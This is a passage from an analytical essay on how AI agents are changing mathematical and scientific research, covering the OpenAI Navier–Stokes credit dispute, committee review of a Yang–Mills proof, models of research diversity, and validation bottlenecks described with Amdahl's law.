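The example suggests that companies will be quick to publish famous theorems, which bring a lot of credit and have little use in products, and more reluctant to publish better training methods, even if other researchers could learn more from them. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the first part of this prediction. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that the company released the result to report on the progress of its models and does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that company representatives said at a news conference that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

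Customers and investors are in much the same position as David's patrons, since few of them can judge a new model for themselves. A proof that anyone can check in Lean gives them public evidence of what the model can do. But the company earns its reputation by publishing the proof, and it can keep the model that found it private. Hooke's readers, by contrast, could at least try his experiment once they knew the law.

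### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge had worked together privately for about a year before OpenAI started on the problem. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They started from work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown that some fluid equations can break down under an irregular outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge extended this to smooth forces. By 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They then spent two weeks trying to turn the machine-written argument into a readable paper.

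OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including those with an outside force. Nearly a hundred agents also worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and showed that these can break down without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and passed the best ideas between groups. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair made it public.

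Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that the proof used a smooth force. He says almost nobody else was trying this approach, and a model would not arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. He has also said he doesn't know whether the company used his data and is not accusing anyone.

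The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that the two sides give different accounts of their private talks on 6 September. According to Buckmaster's account in Scientific American, OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result that would acknowledge that the company's model had solved the problem. He alleges that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, he says, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI says it offered to release the results at the same time and to recognise the pair's priority.

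If Buckmaster's account is right, the paper's only author would have been someone who had not seen the proof when he received the offer. Readers would then have learned very little from the byline about who made the discovery or who could answer questions about it.

OpenAI's position on the data became firmer over time. In its announcement, the company said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Its research chief, Mark Chen, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI has since said its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

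The Euler results are some evidence in OpenAI's favor, because its agents proved a different statement from the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the two approaches appeared different. But the Navier–Stokes proof does use a smooth force, as the pair had planned. Outsiders can't settle the question from the published proofs, since OpenAI holds the logs and the training data.

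Even if no data was shared, the rumour was useful to OpenAI. Altman admitted that the company started its effort after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, because "we were curious if ours could do it too". Knowing that somebody has solved a problem makes an expensive attempt at it seem much more worthwhile. A mathematician who mentions a promising result to colleagues therefore gives useful information to anyone who can put ten thousand agents to work within days.

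Giving credit to whoever publishes first favours Buckmaster and Alpöge on Euler and OpenAI on Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their Euler result just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI recognises that they were first. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof the next day. But the rule also penalised the pair for taking time over their writing. They released the papers before they had finished revising them, and Buckmaster apologised for the poor writing.

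The dispute also gives other researchers a reason to be more secretive. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, asks what happens when a company that sells research tools to scientists can also compete with them on a far larger budget. OpenAI says that it doesn't train on enterprise customers' inputs or outputs by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. A researcher who doesn't trust these rules could keep drafts away from the company's tools and work more slowly, or publish early to establish priority.

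The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the Millennium Prize problems in 2000, will formally decide who gets credit. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that the institute wrote its rules when computers and formal verification were far less capable. The update still defends the principles behind those rules, which are correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and says that an unhurried evaluation remains valuable. A slow process will at least leave time to work out how much credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve.

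### The Yang–Mills committee and earlier work

On 26 October, OpenAI announced its next major results, in mathematics, computer science and physics, and gave outside experts control over their publication. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese article on the physics result, the experts OpenAI had asked to study the proofs would also identify the earlier work the proofs relied on and decide how to make the material public.

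The physics result was a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, received the proof and withheld it while reviewing it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that they had not expected or requested OpenAI's claim, and thought they had a responsibility to check it before passing it on. They wanted a policy they could apply to anyone.

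On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said that they were still comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the proof appeared online a week later, with part of the material still missing. OpenAI therefore had a public claim for two weeks to a discovery that other physicists could not read. Hooke had held such a claim for two years, without a committee to check his work.

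The review found problems that Lean could not have detected. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. Douglas and colleagues also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

They saw these faults as a reason to hold such material for a short, fixed period, so that readers can get an assessment with it. But they also decided that a group should not set the policy it applies, and they want the physics community to decide, preferably through a professional society. Until it does, they will release material without delay. On 25 November they published everything else OpenAI had sent them, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about.

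This seems a reasonable compromise for a result that many experts want to read. It would work less well for an obscure paper, which might keep its "unassessed" label forever.

Academics have less reason to publish new ideas if companies collect the recognition for the ones they already published. When credit is missing, readers also lose the link to the earlier work, where they might find a mistake or an idea that the new proof did not use. Agents need that link too, even though they don't need recognition. It may be hard to reconstruct because a model can use an idea from its training without any record of where it came from, and Lean has no way to list the papers that inspired a proof.

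### Results that stay unpublished

In September OpenAI said the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had also solved more than 100 other open problems across most areas of mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that OpenAI had not published these results when they finished their paper that month. The company had also announced an independent advisory group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group is to advise OpenAI on how to assess and communicate new results, and to help coordinate the release of the unpublished ones.

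Some major results have come out since. The mathematical part of the October announcement was a proof, in all dimensions, of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread. According to DoNews, the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis at the same time, and the Yang–Mills material followed in November. Even if all of these came from the September list, they would account for only a few of the 100 problems.

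There is a good case for not releasing a hundred difficult proofs at once, because mathematicians would have no time to read them or trace their sources. But during the delay, a doctoral student could spend two years on a problem that OpenAI's model had already solved. A public list of solved problems would prevent some of this wasted work, though it might discourage people from looking for a second proof that could be more instructive than the first.

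Publishing a discovery can also be dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, although they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Security researchers have long followed a similar custom of warning whoever can repair a fault before publishing the details.

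Like an anagram, the announcement let the companies claim a discovery without revealing it, but this claim had outside confirmation. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Independent cryptographers still can't check the work or see whose earlier research it relied on. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so others may well find them too. Withholding the methods will therefore probably allow time to replace the algorithms, but it won't keep the weaknesses secret for good.

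## Whether many agents explore different ideas or the same ones

Laboratories that hide their results from one another can easily do the same research twice. But researchers who see every result may all take up the same approach before anyone has properly tested the alternatives, which is called premature convergence. If that approach is wrong, nobody will be left working on the right one. Philosophers of science worked out when premature convergence is likely long before anyone could run ten thousand agents.

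### Why some researchers should back the less likely idea

Alfred Wegener had proposed that the continents move, but in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had seemingly rigorous arguments that no force could move them. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Wegener's idea anyway. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that geology was better off because they persisted, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

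His main example is an imaginary molecule whose structure chemists want to discover. They can study X-ray images of it or guess at the structure and build models. X-rays are more likely to work, so if each chemist chooses the more promising method, they will all use X-rays. If only model-building can give the answer, they will never find it.

Kitcher supposes that a method with *n* chemists succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly adding chemists raises the chance toward *p*. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *p* is 50% for X-rays and 30% for models, and *k* is 0.2. Each chemist who joins a method then closes about 18% of the gap between its current chance of success and *p*. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that one of them does is the sum of their chances.

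| How the 20 chemists divide | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|
| All 20 use X-rays | 49% |
| 11 use X-rays and 9 build models (the best division) | 70% |
| 14 use X-rays and 6 build models | 68% |

Chemists who care only about winning a prize would arrive at the last of these divisions by themselves. Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a chance of about 2.5%, while a chemist who switches to building models has a 5.4% chance. Others will follow until six are building models, when switching no longer improves a chemist's chance. As a group, selfish chemists do almost as well as they would under the best possible division, and much better than if they all picked the more promising method.

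The pursuit of credit doesn't always work this well. Some methods achieve little until many people use them, so a chemist who switches alone gains nothing, and a large community can get stuck with the method it already uses. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group of students to the neglected method at once.

Prizes don't motivate agents, but an operator can assign them to different methods, a hundred at a time if necessary. This gives the operator nearly as much power as the "philosopher-monarch" whom Kitcher imagines directing all of science, but the monarch also knows how promising each theory is, which no operator does. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes later models that drop this assumption and treat research as a landscape that scientists discover only by exploring. According to Asaria and colleagues, much of the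 progress in several such models comes from mavericks, who avoid the approaches others have taken. Theorists still disagree about when a mixture of mavericks and followers does better.

### When sharing every result does harm

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) examines what happens when researchers learn one another's results. Zollman imagines four medical researchers, A to D, who can use an old treatment or a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment they think is probably better. They already understand the old treatment well, so only trying the new one can show which is better.

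At the start, C and D favour the new treatment and try it. It is better, but both happen to get disappointing results. Results like theirs have a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The table shows how likely each researcher thinks it is that the new treatment is better.

| Researcher | At the start | After seeing both results | If C and D keep their results to themselves |
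|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If the researchers share everything, all four become less than 50% confident that the new treatment is better, so they use the old one. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so no later evidence can correct the mistake. If C and D keep their results to themselves, D still favours the new treatment and runs another trial, which may well go better. Both researchers will be this unlucky 16% of the time.

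Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each network. Researchers in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but took much longer. He found the same trade-off between speed and reliability when he tested every possible network of six researchers.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values and found that the harm from sharing everything mostly disappeared. Zollman's old treatment worked 50% of the time and his new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51% reduced the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage. Sharing everything was less reliable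 than the ring only when researchers were few, had little data or were comparing nearly equal treatments.

Larger groups had much less to gain from isolation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and needed an average of 20 rounds. The ring found it in every run but needed an average of 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that hiding data is an odd remedy when data are scarce. They prefer stubborn researchers who keep testing both treatments, or stricter standards of evidence for dropping one.

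These results are reassuring for a population of ten thousand agents only if the agents begin with different views. The model gives every researcher a different, random starting belief, so among 100 researchers, some will almost certainly favour the new treatment at first. A hundred copies of one AI model may all start with the same belief. If they all think the new treatment is probably worse, none will ever try it, whatever results they share.

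### Groups that meet only occasionally

The researchers in Zollman's model choose between two treatments and never combine them. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) gave people a problem whose best solutions require combining separate lines of discovery. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, they recruited 144 students at the University of Montpellier and put them in groups of six.

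Each student had 72 attempts to improve a virtual remedy by combining ingredients three at a time. Two of the first combinations unlocked new ingredients and started separate lines of discovery, A and B. After three discoveries on one line, a student could progress further only by combining its ingredients with those from the other line.

In half the groups, everyone saw the other five members' remedies after every attempt. In the others, students worked in pairs and saw another pair's work during occasional visits. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but they stopped improving after 35 attempts on average. Six of the twelve reached the third discovery on line A and four reached it on line B, but none reached both. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups reached both and then combined them.

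The students copied a useful new ingredient within two attempts almost 70% of the time, so everyone in a fully connected group ended up following the first line that succeeded. Partly connected groups could also lack variety. In three of the five that failed, all three pairs had followed the same line, so they had nothing to combine.

Derex and Boyd's task required combining discoveries, but not all research does. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, players searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere at any time, and better-connected groups did better. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is closer to Derex and Boyd's task, since it joined two quite different ideas. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes later modelling in which an intermediate number of links can work best, because groups with too few links never combine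 their discoveries.

*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar design with six copies of a language model, in a game where players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. Copies that worked in pairs and occasionally visited other pairs did better than fully connected groups, but only if they reproduced one another's discoveries perfectly, and in practice they were slow to do so. The models are long out of date, and one playing alone explored no better than a program that chose at random.

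### How often models repeat themselves

Asaria and colleagues take their figure for duplicate ideas from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model, generate 4,000 research ideas on each topic. A program converted each idea into numbers representing its meaning and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Of the 4,000 ideas, 200 (5%) were not duplicates. New ideas became rarer as the list grew, until almost none appeared.

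That result depends on the method. Each new idea had to differ from all the earlier ones, so even very inventive people asked for 4,000 ideas on one narrow topic would repeat themselves more as the list grew. Within weeks, *Nova* (2024) showed that better search also helps. It had a model plan which literature to look up before each round of ideas, and this produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as the same approach without the planning.

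Similarity scores may also exaggerate the problem. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ideas from people and language models, using similarity scores and a count of the categories the ideas fell into. People's ideas were more varied on both measures, but the gap was two to three times as large with the similarity scores. The paper also distinguishes two reasons for a lack of variety: starting from the same place and getting stuck after starting. Copies of one model are especially likely to start from the same place unless operators give them different material to read.

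Later measurements suggest that models still produce a narrower range of ideas than people do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) classified the central ideas of human papers and ideas from language models by the gap each tried to fill and the kind of contribution it made, and found that the models' ideas were substantially less varied. This is compatible with experiments in which experts rated models' ideas as novel, because ideas that each seem novel alone can still resemble one another.

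None of these studies repeated the 4,000-idea count with a current model, so the 5% figure measures only one system from 2024, though the tendency behind it also appears in later systems.

### What agents do when they can see the scores

Agents that start with different ideas may still abandon them. *A Society of AI Scientists*, the study of 936 agents, included controlled trials in which some agents could see one another's scores. Maier reports that those agents converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Derex and Boyd's students did much the same when they could see everyone's remedies.

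Crowding around an early leader can be right, because the leader may have the best approach, but if it doesn't, nobody will find out. Zhang and colleagues' agents at NVIDIA shared every result and made nearly all their progress in their earliest attempts, so they may have had this problem. A second group of agents that couldn't see the first group's scores might show whether a better approach was available.

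Scores are particularly likely to make agents crowd into the same approach because they show which approach is ahead but not why. An agent that reads about a failed experiment can learn what to avoid and still try something new. Operators might therefore get most of the benefit of a shared record by showing agents the methods and failures first and the rankings later, though nobody has tested this.

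### Crowding in human research

Human researchers crowd around successes too, and the success of AI has drawn many of them to it. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured how unevenly researchers' attention was spread over keywords with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2025 it had reached 0.33.

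Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55%. Lu and colleagues also counted 918,862 moves by researchers between subfields, nearly 54% of them into AI. Mid-career, fairly well-established researchers were the most likely to move into AI.

Lu and colleagues tracked individual ideas by treating each noun that became established in papers' abstracts as an idea, and counted it as dead after three years without regular use. Each breakthrough set off a burst of new ideas, followed by a decline. The decline was modest after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the boom in deep learning, and severe after the Transformer. The number of active ideas also seems to have begun falling since large language models took off in 2022, but Lu and colleagues say it is too early to be sure. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after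 the imaging technique cryo-EM and the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

They conclude that a dominant approach can use up the variety of ideas that its successor would have come from. AI itself shows why variety matters, because a minority of researchers kept working on neural networks for decades after most had dismissed them. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas, because vocabulary shrinks when researchers agree on standard terms, even if their ideas remain as varied as before. Concentrating on one approach can also be an efficient way to develop something that works.

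The study is also about AI as a subject of research. It shows that AI's success drew computer scientists towards AI, probably partly because of jobs and funding. It doesn't show that a biologist or historian who uses an AI system studies a narrower range of questions than a colleague who doesn't. Human research could also narrow if many researchers take suggestions from the same few models, but these data can't measure that effect.

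### Keeping a population varied

Mixing models from different companies is the easiest way to try to make agents' ideas more varied, but the evidence that it works is divided. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) collected 25 product ideas from each of four companies' models and found that the 100 ideas together were almost as varied as people's. One model on its own repeatedly suggested desk organisers. But *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers gave similar solutions to creative tasks, mostly digital and technological ones. Better prompts made individual ideas more novel but did not make the whole set much more varied. Neither study tested research ideas.

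Mixed populations of agents have produced new results in research. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents from different model families working in Station without a coordinator. They worked on 12 mathematical construction problems and two further case studies, and obtained new results on five problems. One result was a set of new arrangements of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central one in eleven dimensions. The agents also proved theorems explaining how some of their constructions worked. There was no matching population built on a single model family, so it is unclear whether the mixture was responsible for the results.

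Delayed sharing has better evidence behind it, at least in people. Station and Research City both use forms of it. Waiting is also less of a drawback when an experiment takes minutes than when it takes a year. However, the ring of 100 simulated researchers needed about a hundred times as many rounds as the fully connected group and was less than one percentage point more reliable. Delay makes most sense when the alternatives are hard to tell apart or may later need combining.

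Some evidence from agents supports stubbornness, the remedy that Rosenstock and colleagues prefer. Station's agents recovered fewer of the withheld findings without the supervisor that kept them to a research direction. But Du and Chung removed the periodic self-review at the same time, so how much the supervisor helped is unknown.

A funder can also reserve money for risky work. Asaria and colleagues cite research finding that, in the life sciences, long grants that tolerated early failure led to more novel work. They have not yet tested this on agents. Research City has roles for risk-takers, but when its mayor asked for better pretraining, the labs still converged on growing small models into larger ones. A later call that named no direction drew proposals on unrelated topics, so the wording of a call may affect variety as much as the agents' roles do. Kitcher's model suggests that each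 risky project must also receive enough agents to give its method a real chance.

Some well-meant rules could make a population less varied. Several machine learning conferences now require authors to review more papers if they submit more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of them very prolific, who scored papers according to their own tastes. The prolific five came to do most of the reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around fewer topics. The simulation is deliberately simple, but it is relevant to Törnberg's proposal that operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing. An operator with thousands of agents could easily do most of a journal's reviewing, and the way its models score papers would then influence what everyone else could publish.

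Every remedy also keeps some agents working on ideas that will fail. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that preserve variety can prevent a community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston when almost every other chemist had abandoned it, and Kitcher thinks this did chemistry no harm. If half the chemists had joined him, the damage would have been considerable. An operator who reserves computing time for unlikely ideas therefore needs a rule for reducing that time as the evidence against them grows.

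## How much faster research goes when institutions are bypassed

An operator needs evidence against an unlikely idea before giving it up, and gathering that evidence takes time however many agents are available. Referees, editors and committees also take time. Agents can write a paper in hours, but other researchers can't rely on it until every remaining step is done, however slow.

### Speeding up one part of a process

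Suppose that a fraction *p* of the time goes on steps that agents make *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer does little to speed up the parts of a program that must run one after another.

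If a result takes six weeks to produce and four weeks to check and accept, and agents speed up only production, *p* is 0.6.

| What changes | Weeks to produce | Weeks to check | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Production becomes 20 times as fast | 0.3 | 4 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Production takes no time at all | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Production becomes 20 times as fast and checking 5 times | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
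| Production becomes 20 times as fast and nobody checks | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 33 |

The last row explains the appeal of bypassing institutions, but it counts unchecked results as finished ones.

Economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a calculation by Chad Jones that even infinite automation of all cognitive work, roughly a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. The formula gives the same answer when *p* is one third and *s* is infinite.

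Amdahl's law gives the time for a single result and doesn't account for queues. Suppose 100 results arrive each week and reviewers can handle 20. The backlog grows by 80 a week and reaches 4,160 after a year. If reviewers take the results in order, one that arrives after two weeks waits eight weeks for review to start. Including production and review, it takes 12.3 weeks, which is longer than before agents were introduced. A result that arrives at the end of the year waits four years for review to start.

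Sensible reviewers would pick the 20 most promising-looking results out of the 100 instead of taking them in order, and those would probably be better than the 20 they would otherwise have received. Mass production could therefore raise the quality of accepted research without making any of it arrive sooner, as long as reviewers can tell from a quick look which results are promising.

### Where the time goes now

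OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents at the company finish research tasks without human help. The percentages in the table below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column applies the formula, assuming that successful tasks take no time and people do the others from scratch.

| Task | Finished without help | Speed-up on these tasks |
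|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March 2026 | 23% | 1.3 |
| Two to four hours, October 2026 | 46% | 1.9 |
| Four to eight hours, March 2026 | 13% | 1.1 |
| Four to eight hours, October 2026 | 35% | 1.5 |
| Monitoring training runs, August to October 2026 | 79% | 4.8 |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users, August to October 2026 | 25% | 1.3 |

The real gains could be larger, because a failed attempt may still save some work, or smaller, because someone has to notice that it failed. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. With agents finishing nearly half of such tasks unaided, people would get through them less than twice as fast, unless the failed attempts also help.

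Scientists elsewhere report a smaller gain. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. Doing 40 hours' work in 33 is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The researchers put most of the saved time back into research.

Much of that extra research seems to be piling up. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. For 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among the scientists who work faster with AI, 46% spend over a quarter of the time they save checking its answers. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI,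 and people can misjudge how much time a tool has saved them.

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic gave 400 social scientists two months of access to its coding agent, Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. A bottleneck late in the process could explain this, but six months is also a short time in which to finish a social science paper. The control group also used AI, with 35% using it for data analysis compared with 42% of those given access, so the trial tested only a small increase in AI use.

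Researchers who chose to adopt coding agents did produce more than those who didn't. But the adopters may already have been more productive, so the trial deserves more weight.

The slow step sometimes comes before any institution is involved. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect to need months to review what their agents wrote in weeks, and abolishing journals would not shorten that review. They point out that journals assume an author has already checked a paper, so referees provide a second check. The first check is missing when researchers can produce more than they can read.

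Preprint servers have come under the same pressure. arXiv, the server that most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Monthly submissions doubled in about eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, and on 1 October arXiv limited how many papers anyone could submit.

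### The validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. It calls this the validation bottleneck and concludes that, in much of science, lab work determines how fast research goes.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an agent from Google DeepMind. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own ranked first. Google DeepMind says this would have saved Penadés years, and it probably would have. But he recognised the right explanation because his team had already done the experiments, whereas anyone else would still have had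 five hypotheses to test.

The example also shows a weakness in the bottleneck argument, because better hypotheses mean fewer wasted tests. Suppose each test takes four weeks. If one hypothesis in ten is right, a laboratory needs 40 weeks of testing on average for each success. If an agent's suggestions are right one time in four, the laboratory needs 16 weeks, even though each test still takes four. Agrawal and colleagues include this possibility in a model of research with four stages, from choosing questions to testing answers. They multiply the productivity of the stages together, so doubling the productivity of any one stage doubles the total.

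A little evidence suggests that agents can choose well. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his worked, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to establish a success rate, and Google DeepMind had a strong incentive to choose a favourable case.

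Others expect machines to remove the bottleneck by doing the checking as well. Operators can copy a reviewer agent as easily as an author agent, so review could grow as fast as production. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a mathematical agent called Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion" if people have to read everything, and he wants automated verification to become standard. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect proof assistants and agent reviewers to do some of the checking. They want institutions to decide now what they will do if agents become as reliable as expert reviewers.

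The more results agents produce, the larger the share machines must settle without a person. If agents produce 100 results a week and people can review 20, machines must settle the other 80% to keep the backlog from growing. If production rises to 1,000 a week and people can still review only 20, machines must settle 98%. Machine checking therefore has to keep improving as production rises, and if reviewing agents share the blind spots of the agents that produced the results, more mistakes will get through.

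### Mathematics, software and laboratories

Mathematics is the best case for automatic checking. Formalizing and checking OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took only about 16% of the total time. The proof assistant Lean can't yet express every branch of mathematics conveniently, but Aletheia pairs a program that writes proofs with one that checks them in ordinary mathematical language and sends back any flaws. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems within the week allowed. Some results still move only as fast as people can work on them. The committee on OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof spent weeks comparing definitions and tracing earlier work.

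Software can be almost as quick to check when there is a clear test. For example, a programmer can often confirm a security vulnerability by running the attack. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which tracks discoveries over time instead of papers or hours saved, finds that people reported vulnerabilities in projects such as cURL, OpenSSL and Firefox much faster in 2026 than in 2025. The counts may partly reflect how many people were looking. Agents gathered the data, so some mistakes probably remain. Other software is harder, and the low success rate on code for serving models suggests that being able to run the program isn't enough by itself.

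Laboratory research would still take time without reviewers, because cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish. If cells must grow for three weeks of a ten-week project, the project can't go more than about 3.3 times as fast, even if agents do everything else instantly.

A laboratory with enough equipment can run many experiments at once, but only if they don't depend on one another's results. Ten independent three-week experiments can finish in three weeks, but if each needs the previous one's result, they take 30 weeks no matter how much equipment the laboratory has. Cumulative research consists largely of experiments that build on earlier results, so the time experiments take limits its progress more than it limits the number of papers.

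Robots can still remove the waiting between experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and scan materials day and night, about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams, the system wakes a graduate student, who tries to fix it remotely. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that the experiments such labs can automate are mostly certain kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

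Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) modelled how these differences might affect output. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI and rise by at most 15 to 16 times if AI did everything that isn't physical. These figures are scenarios, not forecasts, and apply to fields with little laboratory work. Speeding up one popular task would do much less. Researchers spend an estimated 27.6% of their time on data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), so even instant analysis would make their work only 1.4 times as fast.

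### Which delays are worth keeping

In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* eventually published a correction. The scrutiny took far longer than the experiments, but it changed what other chemists could safely rely on.

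A delay like this is worthwhile if it saves later researchers more time than it takes. Suppose one result in ten is wrong, and 20 groups each waste three weeks on every wrong result. That is 60 wasted weeks per wrong result, or an average of six per published result, so a four-week check that catches the errors saves time overall. If the 20 groups are instead populations of agents that each lose three hours, the check takes far more time than it saves, and it would be quicker to publish at once and correct mistakes later. Skipping checks therefore makes much more sense for a calculation that agents can rerun than for a drug target on which other laboratories will spend a year.

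Time in a queue is different, because nobody is examining the paper. If a referee needs two days to read a manuscript but takes three months to start, the referee finds no errors during those three months. Repeating at one journal a review just done at another is also mostly wasted effort, though new referees sometimes find something. Delay can also help by giving groups time to develop different approaches before they see one another's results, but an editor's backlog is a clumsy way to arrange that.

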